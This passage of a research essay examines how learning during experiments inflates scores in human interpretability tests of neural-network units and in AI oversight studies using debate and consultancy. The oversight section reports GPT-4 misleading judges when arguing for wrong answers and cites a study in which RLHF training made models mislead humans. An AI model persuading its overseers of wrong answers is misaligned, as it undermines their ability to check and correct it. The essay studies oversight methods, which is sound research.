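for every image. Images with the highest results count as strong and those with the lowest as weak. The researcher then picks references and queries exactly as for a real unit. The category is consistent, so people can learn it and apply it to new pictures, but the training process never singled it out.

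Suppose raters trained with feedback on both kinds of category produce these averages, always on new images and without feedback at the time of the test:

| | First encounter | After training | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model's concepts | 62% | 85% | 23 points |
| Random directions | 55% | 75% | 20 points |

Raters improved by 23 points on the units, but they also improved by 20 points on random directions. People are good at learning from 40 trials with feedback, and they learned only slightly more from these units than from arbitrary directions. Reporting only the 85% would hide this and make the units look highly interpretable. The selectivity after training is 85 − 75 = 10 points, and 7 of those 10 were present when raters first saw the units.

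Units with natural concepts might start at 92% and end at 95%. Their gain would be much smaller than the control's, which would be a good sign because the raters had little left to learn.

This arithmetic depends on the scale, though. Raters given the model's concepts started higher, so they had less room to improve. They gained 23 of a possible 38 points (61%), while raters given the random directions gained 20 of a possible 45 (44%). The odds of a correct answer rose by a factor of about 3.5 for the model's concepts and 2.5 for the random directions. On either scale, the model's concepts look clearly easier to learn. Researchers should choose the scale before they see the data, or use controls that start at about the same accuracy as the model's concepts, which makes the choice of scale much less important.

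### Code length for a rater

Code length can summarise a rater's whole learning curve in one number. Before getting feedback, she says how likely she thinks it is that her answer is correct, from 50% for a guess upwards. If *p*ᵢ is the probability that she gave to the option that turned out to be correct on trial *i*, then

*L* = −Σ log₂ *p*ᵢ

This is the formula for probes with one trial per block. Feedback corresponds to the tags that Bob has already received, so the measure best fits the group with feedback.

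A guess costs 1 bit whether or not it is correct. At 90% confidence, a correct answer costs log₂(1/0.9) = 0.152 bits and a wrong one costs log₂(1/0.1) = 3.32 bits. A rater who states 90% throughout and gets 36 of 40 trials right therefore needs

36 × 0.152 + 4 × 3.32 ≈ 18.8 bits

Another rater guesses for 20 trials, which takes 20 bits to encode. He then learns the concept, states 90% confidence in each answer, and is right in 18 of the remaining 20 trials. Those trials take 9.4 bits, bringing the total to 29.4, compared with 40 bits for guessing on all 40 trials. Both raters finish at 90%, like the birdwatcher and the newcomer earlier, but his code is more than 10 bits longer because he had to learn the concept first.

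| Rater | Correct answers | Code length |
|---|---|---|
| States 90% throughout | 36 of 40 | 18.8 bits |
| Guesses for 20 trials, then states 90% | 18 of the last 20 | 29.4 bits |
| States 80% throughout | 32 of 40 | 28.9 bits |
| States 99% throughout | 36 of 40 | 27.1 bits |
| States 60% throughout | 36 of 40 | 31.8 bits |
| Guesses throughout | about 20 of 40 | 40 bits |

The table also shows that a rater who half understands the unit from start to finish (80% throughout) has almost the same code length as the one who understood nothing and then nearly everything, so code length can't replace the curve.

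The bigger weakness is that code length depends on how well people judge their own accuracy. The modest rater who states 60% knows the concept as well as the rater in the top row, but her code is longer than the code of the rater who guessed half the time. In Zimmermann and colleagues' 2023 study, more confident answers were usually more accurate when the references were photographs. When the references were synthetic images, this was true for at most two models. Colin and colleagues asked people to describe features in words and found that average confidence was highest for DINOv2, an image model that came last or second to last on all their measures of interpretability.

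Paying raters more for shorter codes would encourage them to state their confidence honestly, because someone who is right 90% of the time gets the shortest expected code by stating 90%. The scale should stop at about 99%, because a single wrong answer at 100% would make the code infinitely long. A study could also replace stated confidence with the accuracy of the other raters in the group on each trial, using that as *p*. This would give a code length for the group but lose some of the differences between individuals.

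The equivalent of selectivity is the control's code length minus the code length of the model's concept. A large positive difference means raters needed much less evidence for the model's concept than for an unfamiliar one.

### How much would it cost?

Zimmermann and colleagues paid raters $2.79 for 55 trials, or about 5 cents per trial. At that rate, the 80-trial main session would cost about $4 and the retest about $1.

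A study of 30 units, each with its own random direction, has 60 categories. If it trains 20 raters with feedback and 20 without on each category, it needs 2,400 raters and about $12,000, before platform fees and the cost of rejected sessions. A few dozen more raters could cover the random categories. Eighty trials is probably near the limit for one sitting, since Zimmermann and colleagues worried that people would lose focus or start guessing in tasks of 100 trials or more.

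If every answer were independent, the study would need about 7,000 answers for each of the four percentages in the worked example to have an 80% chance of distinguishing a gain of 23 points from a gain of 20. It would collect more than that, with 24,000 first encounters for each kind of category and 12,000 answers in each group's transfer test.

The answers aren't independent, however, because some units are much easier than others. In a pilot by Zimmermann and colleagues, scores had a standard deviation of 15 points across units. If gains vary as much, the difference between the average gains of 30 units and 30 controls would have a standard error of about 4 points, however many people take part. The study could show that the control matches most of the gain, but not whether the remaining 3 points are real.

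The same 2,400 sessions could instead cover 200 units, with three raters per group, which would lower the standard error to about 1.5 points at best. Colin and colleagues made a similar choice after a pilot with 80 units. Estimates from 30 of these units with all their trials varied by 1.4 points. Estimates from all 80 units varied by 2.8 points with three trials on a single image, but by 0.8 points with one trial on each of ten images, so it matters to vary the images as well as the units.

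Three raters per group are far too few to draw conclusions about a particular unit. That requires about 20 raters, as in the original plan, and even then the accuracy on a single trial has a standard error of up to 11 points. Averaging ten trials reduces this to about 3.5 points, or somewhat more if raters differ a lot. A researcher has to decide whether to study a network or a few important units inside it.

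Researchers are unlikely to run the four-stage design on every unit of a model because it would cost too much. Zimmermann and colleagues estimated that their simpler test would cost about $25,000 for all of GoogLeNet's roughly 7,000 units. The four-stage design would cost over $400,000, even with only three raters per group.

### What if the control is a bad match?

The worked example assumes that random directions are unfamiliar to people, which may be wrong. Korznikov, Galichin and Dontsov (2026), in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, compared trained sparse autoencoders with versions that had either their directions or their pattern of activity fixed at random values. The average interpretability scores were 0.90 for the trained versions and 0.87 for the random ones. Training may add little that people could understand, or the scoring method may give high marks too easily. In either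 case, a random direction used as a control may look like a sensible concept.

Earlier results are more favourable to training. *Sparse Autoencoders Find Highly Interpretable Features in Language Models* (2023) reports that learned features consistently beat its baselines, especially in early layers. But it found that the individual neuron-like coordinates of one part of the network were no more interpretable than random directions. The result may also depend on what is tested. *Automatically Interpreting Millions of Features in Large Language Models* (2024) tested how changing a feature affects a model's output, and found that random features had effects nobody could interpret, even in late layers.

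If a random direction happens to pick out dogs, raters will do well on it immediately, and the units' head start will look smaller than it is. A direction that nobody can learn makes every unit look good by comparison. Raters' first encounters with the controls show which ones have this problem. A study should use many random directions, publish the spread of their starting scores, and include some familiar categories, such as dogs, to show what a natural concept looks like under the same conditions.

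*Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure* (2020) raises a related objection to the random labels in Hewitt and Liang's control task. In real English, "love" is sometimes a noun and sometimes a verb, but in the control task it always has the same tag. The paper argues that this makes the task trivial and unlike natural language, because the best strategy is to memorise the tag of every known word and guess the most common tag for the rest. The random category for human raters has the same fault. It can show how much people remember, but remembering is a different skill from learning a concept, so the design also needs random directions.

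*Probing via Prompting* (2022) introduced a method that scored 74.48% on a control task with random parts of speech, only 19.80 points below its score on the real ones. That gap made it the least selective method in the comparison, but the article's other experiments suggested that it was the most selective. The article questions the assumption that only the probe can be responsible for success on random labels, since the representation may make some random tasks easier to learn. People's existing knowledge could also make some random tasks easier. For example, a birdwatcher asked to memorise a random set of birds can remember a godwit and two gulls by name, which is easier than remembering three brown and white shapes, as a newcomer would have to.

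A study can avoid some of these problems by using a separate control for each shortcut. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) used probes to predict which internal states from a model's step-by-step reasoning would help it recover an answer. States from early in the reasoning helped more often, so a probe could score well just by identifying a state's position. In one control, the researchers gave all states from the same position the same random label, which a probe could learn from position alone. In another, they shuffled the real labels among states from the same position, which kept position as useful as before but removed any other useful information. All 50 main probes beat the shuffled version.

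The same method would work with human raters. Suppose most of the images that activate a unit are green. The researcher can shuffle the labels "strong" and "weak" among the green images, and separately among the others. Raters who rely on greenness will do just as well with the shuffled labels, but raters who have found the unit's actual concept will do worse.

Controls can change a study's conclusions. With uninformative references, Colin and colleagues found scores of 60.0% for the network ResNet-50 and 53.6% for ViT-B/32. With normal references, the published scores were 83% and 80%, which put ResNet-50 ahead. But ResNet-50 gained only 23 points over its score with uninformative references, while ViT-B/32 gained 26, which reverses the order. This difference of about 3 points is no larger than the combined margin of error of the two baselines, so the results don't reliably show which network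 is more interpretable.

### Can automated raters help?

A computer program that judges each trial in the same way can't improve from one trial to the next. Klindt, Sanborn and colleagues (2023), in *Identifying Interpretable Visual Features in Artificial and Biological Neural Systems*, built such a program from a measure of how similar two images look. It compares both query images with the nine strong references and chooses the query image that is closest to any reference. They validated it against the choices people made in the 2023 study by Zimmermann and colleagues. On a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement, it reached 0.71 at best, and it worked well only for a network's early layers.

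A year later, Zimmermann, Klindt and Brendel, in *Measuring Per-Unit Interpretability at Scale Without Humans*, did much better with a newer similarity measure called DreamSim, whose makers had adjusted it to match human judgements. For each query image *q*, their program calculates

Δ(*q*) = average similarity to the strong references − average similarity to the weak references

The chance that it chooses correctly is then

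*p* = σ( α · [Δ(*q*⁺) − Δ(*q*⁻)] )

where *q*⁺ is the correct image, *q*⁻ is the wrong one, and σ is a function that turns any number into a probability. The unit's score is the average of *p* over 20 trials. These scores had a correlation of 0.80 with human scores for individual units and 0.98 for averages over whole models. Since each human score rested on only about 30 answers, even a perfect measure would have reached only about 0.82 for individual units.

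The program also predicted how well raters would do on units that people had not judged before. It picked the 42 highest-scoring and 42 lowest-scoring units in each of two networks. A new group of 236 raters did best on the high-scoring units and worst on the low-scoring ones, with randomly chosen units in between.

Human learning can still affect such a measure indirectly. Zimmermann, Klindt and Brendel set the number α so that the program's scores matched the range of human scores for 5% of the units in the 2023 data. The human raters had received feedback on every trial. If that feedback taught them general strategies that raised their scores by a few points, α would carry the increase into every automated score. This should have little effect on how the units rank, because α is the same for all of them. The human scores also can't reflect much learning about particular units, because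 nobody in the 2023 study saw a unit twice.

So a fixed similarity measure is a reasonable substitute for raters who are seeing a unit for the first time. It is also practical at large scale, and Zimmermann and colleagues used one to score more than 70 million units in 835 models. It can't produce a learning curve, but in the proposed design it may be most useful for choosing controls. A researcher could generate thousands of random directions and keep those whose automated scores match the units' scores, so that raters start at about the same accuracy on both.

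A high automated score doesn't always mean that a unit has a meaningful concept. An untrained network scored above chance, apparently because many of its units respond to colour. Zimmermann and colleagues also warn that training networks to score well on the measure may raise their scores without making them any easier for people to understand. *Mechanistic understanding and validation of large AI models with SemanticLens* (2025) reports that computed measures often did better than the participants in user studies, and treats this as evidence that such measures can be more reliable than people. If the goal is to find out what people understand, however, a measure that does better than people may be detecting something they can't see.

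Language models are a different kind of automated rater because they can learn during a test. A model given a few labelled examples in its prompt will often apply the pattern to the next case. According to *Rethinking SAE Evaluation* (2026), two systems dominate the field. In OpenAI's, a language model describes a feature, and a model then uses the description to predict how active the feature will be. EleutherAI's system, Delphi, uses the simpler task of identifying which texts activate the feature, and costs about 150 times less.

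In some ways, a language model would suit the proposed design better than people do. A researcher can give it no examples, then five, then 40, and start again with an empty prompt each time, so the same rater can learn the unit and every control without carry-over. Many models also provide the probability of each possible answer, so the researcher can calculate a code length without asking for confidence ratings.

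A language model used as a rater needs the same controls as a person, because it has read far more than any person and its natural concepts may differ from ours. It might recognise the names of obscure wading birds as readily as a birdwatcher would, and have similar expertise in every other subject. Its scores can also rise for reasons unrelated to concepts. *Scoring Explanations Without Reading Them* (2026) describes structural shortcuts in public evaluation data that could inflate scores. *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers* (2025) states its finding in its title, and that finding is a reason not to rely on such scores alone.

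Researchers can test people and language models side by side. In a small blinded study, *A Distributional View for Visual Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026) had four people and two language models rate the same sets of images under the same rules, and both kinds of rater preferred the same method of making the images. These ratings only recorded impressions of how clear the images were. A stricter comparison would put both through the 40 training trials and check whether their learning curves have the same shape, but no human curves exist yet. If the curves agreed for a few dozen units and their controls, language models could test the thousands of other units that would be too expensive to test with people.

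## What should studies of human oversight do about learning?

Oversight studies test whether people, often with help from an AI, can judge a model's work when they couldn't have done that work themselves. As in interpretability tests, a high score may partly reflect what people learned during the study, for instance because the experimenters kept telling them the correct answers. In real use, overseers may not have correct answers to learn from. But anyone who can run the model can check what its units respond to, so it is feasible to train overseers on the model's concepts. This training takes time, may not carry over to the next model, and might change what overseers notice.

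### Do judges see the correct answers?

Many of these studies use *debate*. Two AI systems, or two people standing in for them, argue for opposite answers to a question, and a judge who knows less than they do decides who is right. The studies usually compare debate with *consultancy*, in which the judge questions a single expert, who argues for the wrong answer half the time.

In one of the newest studies, judges couldn't learn from one debate to the next because each of them saw only one. Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026), in *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, tested 507 people on little-known technologies. In the main condition, people chose between two statements, read a short debate between two copies of Claude Opus 4.5, and chose again. Accuracy rose from 41.3% to 57.6%. With consultancy it went from 51.3% to 48.8%. (*AI Debate Aids Assessment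 of Controversial Claims* (2025) also reports that debate beat consultancy, with human judges and claims about COVID-19.)

The debate group started 10 points lower, though, so it had more room to improve. The final scores differ by only 9 points, and the standard error of that difference is nearly 8 points if the groups had 92 and 80 people, as the percentages imply.

In a kind of transfer test, another group read a debate and then answered a question about a related subtopic. They got 58.4% right, and Carro and colleagues conclude that the benefit of debate carries over. It may, but the 95% confidence interval runs from 49% to 67%, so they could have been guessing.

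In *Confirmation bias* (Recchia, Mangat and colleagues, 2025), 192 participants spent a median of 18 minutes on a tutorial that included tips for questioning a language model. They then answered four two-option questions on law, medicine and the grammar of Lojban, an invented language. They could talk to GPT-3.5, whose first answer was right for three of the four questions. Participants got 55% right before these conversations and 71% after them, but would have got 75% by copying the model's first answers.

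According to the published counts, people ended up right in 72 of the 192 cases where the model's first answer was wrong. But they must also have ended up wrong in about 100 of the 576 cases where its first answer was right.

The tips came from participants in *Measuring Progress on Scalable Oversight for Large Language Models* (Bowman, Hyun and colleagues, 2022), who had worked them out for themselves. Each participant answered 100 questions while chatting with a model, and saw the correct answer after every one. Some got exam questions, and others got questions about a story they had only five minutes to read. Bowman and colleagues acknowledge that revealing the answers has no counterpart in real oversight.

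They looked for learning by comparing the first and second halves of each person's work, and found an average improvement of 0.7%. This is weaker evidence against learning than it looks, because with about 400 answers in each half, the difference has a standard error of about 3 points. A true gain of 6 points would fit the data. People may also have learned most of what they could from the first few questions, which this comparison would miss.

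Recchia and colleagues reanalysed the same data and found that people were less likely to get an exam question right if the conversation had gone beyond one exchange. They suspect that people answered the questions they already knew and copied the model on the rest. If so, part of the high score reflects prior knowledge rather than any skill at oversight. (People probably also ask more about hard questions, which would produce the same pattern.)

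In *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts*, Michael, Mahdi and colleagues (2023) gave judges even more feedback. The questions were about science-fiction stories that only the debaters could read. Judges saw the correct answer after each debate, competed on a leaderboard, and met regularly to discuss debates that had gone wrong. Nobody judged two questions about the same story, so the judges can't have learned the stories. The researchers wanted judges to be as effective as possible, but they warn that such feedback may not be available when people use debate in practice.

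Judges got 84% right with human debaters and 74% with human consultants, but the amount of practice judges had also differed between the two conditions. The researchers began collecting debates in February 2023 and developed the consultancy condition only in June, when judges were already experienced with debates. The difference in accuracy remained barely significant after a statistical adjustment for who the judge was, but that adjustment can't correct for how much practice each judge had at the time.

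All this feedback didn't cure overconfidence. After each session, judges received the score

*S* = log₂ *p* − 0.05*t*

where *p* is the probability they gave to the correct answer at the end, and *t* is the number of times they asked for another round. Apart from the charge for extra rounds, this is the code length from the previous section with its sign reversed. Someone who immediately says 50% and stops scores −1. The average was −0.89 for debates between people but −1.24 for human consultancies. So judges who were right 74% of the time scored worse than someone who refused to commit. The extra rounds explain at most about 0.2 of this, and confident mistakes explain the rest.

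Khan, Hughes and colleagues (2024), in *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers*, used stories from the same collection, with AI debaters. They put 30 people through a training phase and kept 21, choosing those who agreed with one another and explained their decisions well so that the selection didn't rely on the correct answers. An organisation could select real overseers in the same way, but selecting for agreement also rewards shared mistakes. If most judges accept the same bad argument, the one who rejects it looks like the worst judge. The experiment took more than 1,000 hours of judging, so its scores describe selected people with dozens of hours of practice.

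| Study | Practice and feedback | Score with help | Comparison |
|---|---|---|---|
| Carro and colleagues | One debate per person | 57.6% | 41.3% before the debate |
| Recchia and colleagues | Tutorial, then four questions | 71% | 75% for the model alone |
| Khan and colleagues | Training phase, 21 of 30 people kept | 88% | 60% without help |
| Michael and colleagues | Correct answer after every debate, group discussions | 84% | 74% with consultancy |
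| Bowman and colleagues | Correct answer after every question | 75% (exams), 77% (stories) | 57% and 49% without help |

(Guessing gives 25% in the last row and 50% in the others.)

The two debate studies with experienced judges have the highest scores, but training may not be the reason. Their judges also saw verified quotations from the stories, whereas the debaters in the 2026 study had no hidden text to quote. As with the interpretability tests, only a study that randomly assigns feedback could show how much it raises scores.

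### When can anyone check the answer?

To train an overseer on a unit, you can show her any picture, ask whether the unit will be active, and then run the model to find out. This still works after the experiment ends, and for models whose answers no human can evaluate.

Training people to predict how active a unit is can be useful even though a computer can measure it, because overseers have to think about situations that nobody has tried yet and decide whether the unit should matter in them. A measurement can show that a unit is active for a photograph of a job applicant, but people have to judge whether a hiring decision should depend on that unit.

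People often can't check whether the answer to a hard question is correct. Researchers choose questions with known answers for their experiments, but in real use people may turn to debate because nobody knows the answer. Sometimes overseers can get feedback, but it comes late, as with a forecast about next year, or covers only a small sample, as with diagnoses that a costly test can confirm.

A score earned with an answer key may partly carry over to settings without one, depending on what the judges learned. Participants in the 2022 experiment learned to trust the model's facts and to distrust its arithmetic and long chains of reasoning. Those habits suited that model but could mislead someone working with a current one. The debate judges learned to ask a consultant for evidence against the other answer, which might work on many kinds of expert. They also had to pick the answer that the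 question's writer had marked as correct, so feedback could teach them how question writers think, which doesn't help with a question that has no answer key.

A study could measure how much of judges' learning carries over to a new field by giving them the answers while they train in one field, then testing them without answers in another. Bowman and colleagues planned a similar design for their follow-up work, in which participants would practice on a different task from the one in the test.

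Telling judges that they were wrong may not be enough for them to learn. *Verification Learning Theory* (2026), a theoretical model of what people retain from checking an assistant's claims, suggests that novices may learn little from the assistant's errors unless someone explains them.

### What does training cost?

In *Neural correlates of learned categorical perception of visual stimuli with local features*, Pérez-Gay, Sicotte and colleagues (2025) trained people to sort drawings of fish into two invented kinds. The 200 trials with feedback took about 30 minutes, or nine seconds each. At that speed, 40 trials on one unit take six minutes. An overseer could train on 100 units in 10 hours, but a million units would take 100,000 hours, or about 50 years of full-time work, so researchers would have to choose the few concepts that matter most for safety.

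Even these figures hold only if the training works. Only about 40% of people learned to tell the fish apart, although the features that mattered were easy to describe, such as the shape of a fin. People learned one-feature rules much faster in the six-type experiment, but the items in that experiment had only three features. The fish had six, and each drawing appeared for one second.

Explanations can take much less time than practice, as the page of instructions for sexing chicks showed. It probably makes sense to give overseers a written description of a unit first and use practice only for what the description doesn't convey.

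These experiments don't show how long overseers would remember what they learned. The oversight studies weren't designed to measure this, and the fish experiment tested people immediately after training. Retesting people after a week, as in the design proposed earlier, would begin to show how much they retain. Regular use might help people remember a concept, but it could also make them careless. *Verification Learning Theory* leaves open whether people's judgement gets worse when they use an assistant every day and don't notice its errors.

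### What happens when the model changes?

A new model may have a unit so similar to an old one that an overseer easily misses the difference. Suppose the old unit responded to all wading birds, the new one ignores herons, and herons appear in 1 of every 20 pictures. An overseer who keeps predicting the old unit's responses will still be right 95% of the time. A test with 40 random pictures will contain about two herons, so she will seem fully trained even though she is wrong about every heron.

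This problem can be fixed because anyone can check what a unit responds to. Researchers can run both models on the same pictures, find the ones where the units respond differently, and train overseers on those.

The order of training may matter too. In *Curriculum unlearning in humans and neural networks*, Rubruck, Zhang and colleagues (2026) had 207 people learn a category of cartoon bugs in which one feature decided most cases, with some exceptions (Type V in the six-type experiment). Everyone had 240 trials with feedback. By the end, 65% of people were applying both the rule and its exceptions when the exceptions came in gradually after the rule, compared with 44% when the order was random and 19% when the exceptions came mostly at the start.

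A second experiment, with 1,027 people, tested the effect of earlier training. Some people first sorted a different set of bugs by one feature, while others had to combine two features. Everyone then learned a rule with exceptions. These are the shares of people who were using the right strategy in the last block of training:

| Earlier training | Random order | Rule first, then exceptions |
|---|---|---|
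| One feature | 42% | 79% |
| Two features combined | 51% | 73% |

People who had started with a one-feature rule were more inclined to stick to a simple rule in the new task, and the special order helped them more. The effect of earlier training was modest, and overall accuracy on the final test did not differ significantly between the two groups. The results suggest starting an overseer who already knows the old unit with the birds on which both models agree, then adding the herons. This suggestion goes a little beyond the evidence, since people in the experiment learned a new category rather than a changed version of an old one.

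People who judge answers have a harder time preparing for a new model, because they can't find out which of its answers are wrong just by running it. In the 2023 debate study, GPT-4 fooled judges 13% of the time when it argued for the wrong answer as a consultant, while human consultants fooled them 40% of the time. A judge who had practised only on GPT-4 could have been badly overconfident about the next consultant. Training can also make a model's wrong answers more convincing, as Wen and colleagues reported in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (2024), where people were more likely to accept a model's wrong answers after it was trained on human approval.

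### Does learning change what raters notice?

Learning a category can change how similar its members seem. In *Category bias in similarity ratings*, Ashby, Chaloupka and Zeithamova (2023) showed 209 students nine faces, each a blend of two "parent" faces. (This is a different Ashby from the one who proposed COVIS.) The students learned to sort the faces into three families, seeing each face 15 times with feedback.

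For about half the students, the faces in a family shared a parent. After training, these students rated two faces from the same family as more alike than two equally similar faces from different families. The effect was moderate, at 0.44 standard deviations, and came more from rating faces in different families as less alike than from rating faces in the same family as more alike. The other students had to memorise every face, because the faces in a family had no parent in common. They showed no such effect, even the 35 who had learned the families well.

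Similarity ratings might help distinguish raters who have learned a unit's concept from those who have memorised the answers. A study could collect ratings before and after training and compare the average change. The effect is probably too small to classify individual raters.

The change was larger in the fish experiment. On a nine-point scale, people who learned the categories rated fish of different kinds as 1.5 points more different than before, and fish of the same kind as 1.2 points more alike. Ratings changed much less among people who went through the same trials without learning the categories. In those who learned, a brain response about a tenth of a second after a fish appeared also became stronger. Pérez-Gay and colleagues take this as evidence that learning affects perception itself.

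Other psychologists think people only shift their attention, or that they give higher ratings to things they know have the same label. Ashby and colleagues found little sign of the labelling effect but couldn't rule it out. For oversight, the dispute matters mainly because instructions can redirect attention, while a change in perception may be harder to undo.

Either kind of change could make trained raters overlook what the model's categories leave out, though this is a conjecture. Suppose a unit responds to wading birds whether they are healthy or covered in oil. An overseer who has learned to think in this unit's terms may pay less attention to the oil. If the network's mistake is to ignore oil, she would then be less likely to catch it than before the training.

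The best support for this comes from earlier experiments that Rubruck and colleagues cite. People who had learned that colour was irrelevant could go hundreds of trials without noticing that colour now predicted every answer. But those people had a task to do, and nobody had asked them to look for anything unusual. None of these experiments had people search for a model's mistakes, and rating two fish as more alike is not the same as failing to see how they differ. Expertise can also help people notice what is unusual, as a birdwatcher would probably notice an oiled godwit before a newcomer did.

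Researchers could test the conjecture by training half the raters on a unit and half on a control category, then asking each rater to find one mistake that involves something the unit ignores. If training on the unit reduced the success rate from 50% to 40%, the study would need nearly 400 people per group to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference.

### What should a study report?

A few extra figures would let readers judge how much of a score comes from learning. Two invented studies might report them like this:

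| | Test of a unit | Test of debate judges |
|---|---|---|
| Prior exposure | 6 of 40 raters are birdwatchers; none had seen the unit before | 3 of 40 judges had studied the subject; none had judged a debate |
| Feedback | After each of 40 training trials, none in the test | Correct answer after each of 10 practice debates, none in the test |
| First-encounter score | 58% | 64% |
| Score after training | 86% on new pictures | 80% on new questions, 71% in another field |
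| Training time | 6 minutes | 5 hours |

The extra score in the last column matters because, in practice, judges may have to work in fields with no answer key. If the two fields are equally hard, 7 of the 16 points that these judges gained carried over to the second field. To check this, the study would also need some untrained judges in the second field.

Studies should also say whom they left out. Bowman and colleagues removed the best performer from each of their two groups because those people did better alone than the model did. This probably lowered the reported scores. Khan and colleagues removed nine of their 30 judges after the training phase, which probably raised the reported scores.

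First-encounter scores are hard to estimate precisely with a small panel. Twenty-one judges give only 21 first answers, so the standard error is 7 to 11 points. The 2026 study has about 90 first answers for its main condition but can't show what practice would add. A study could measure both first-encounter scores and the effect of practice by having a large group judge one debate each, then training some of them with feedback and testing those judges on new questions without feedback.
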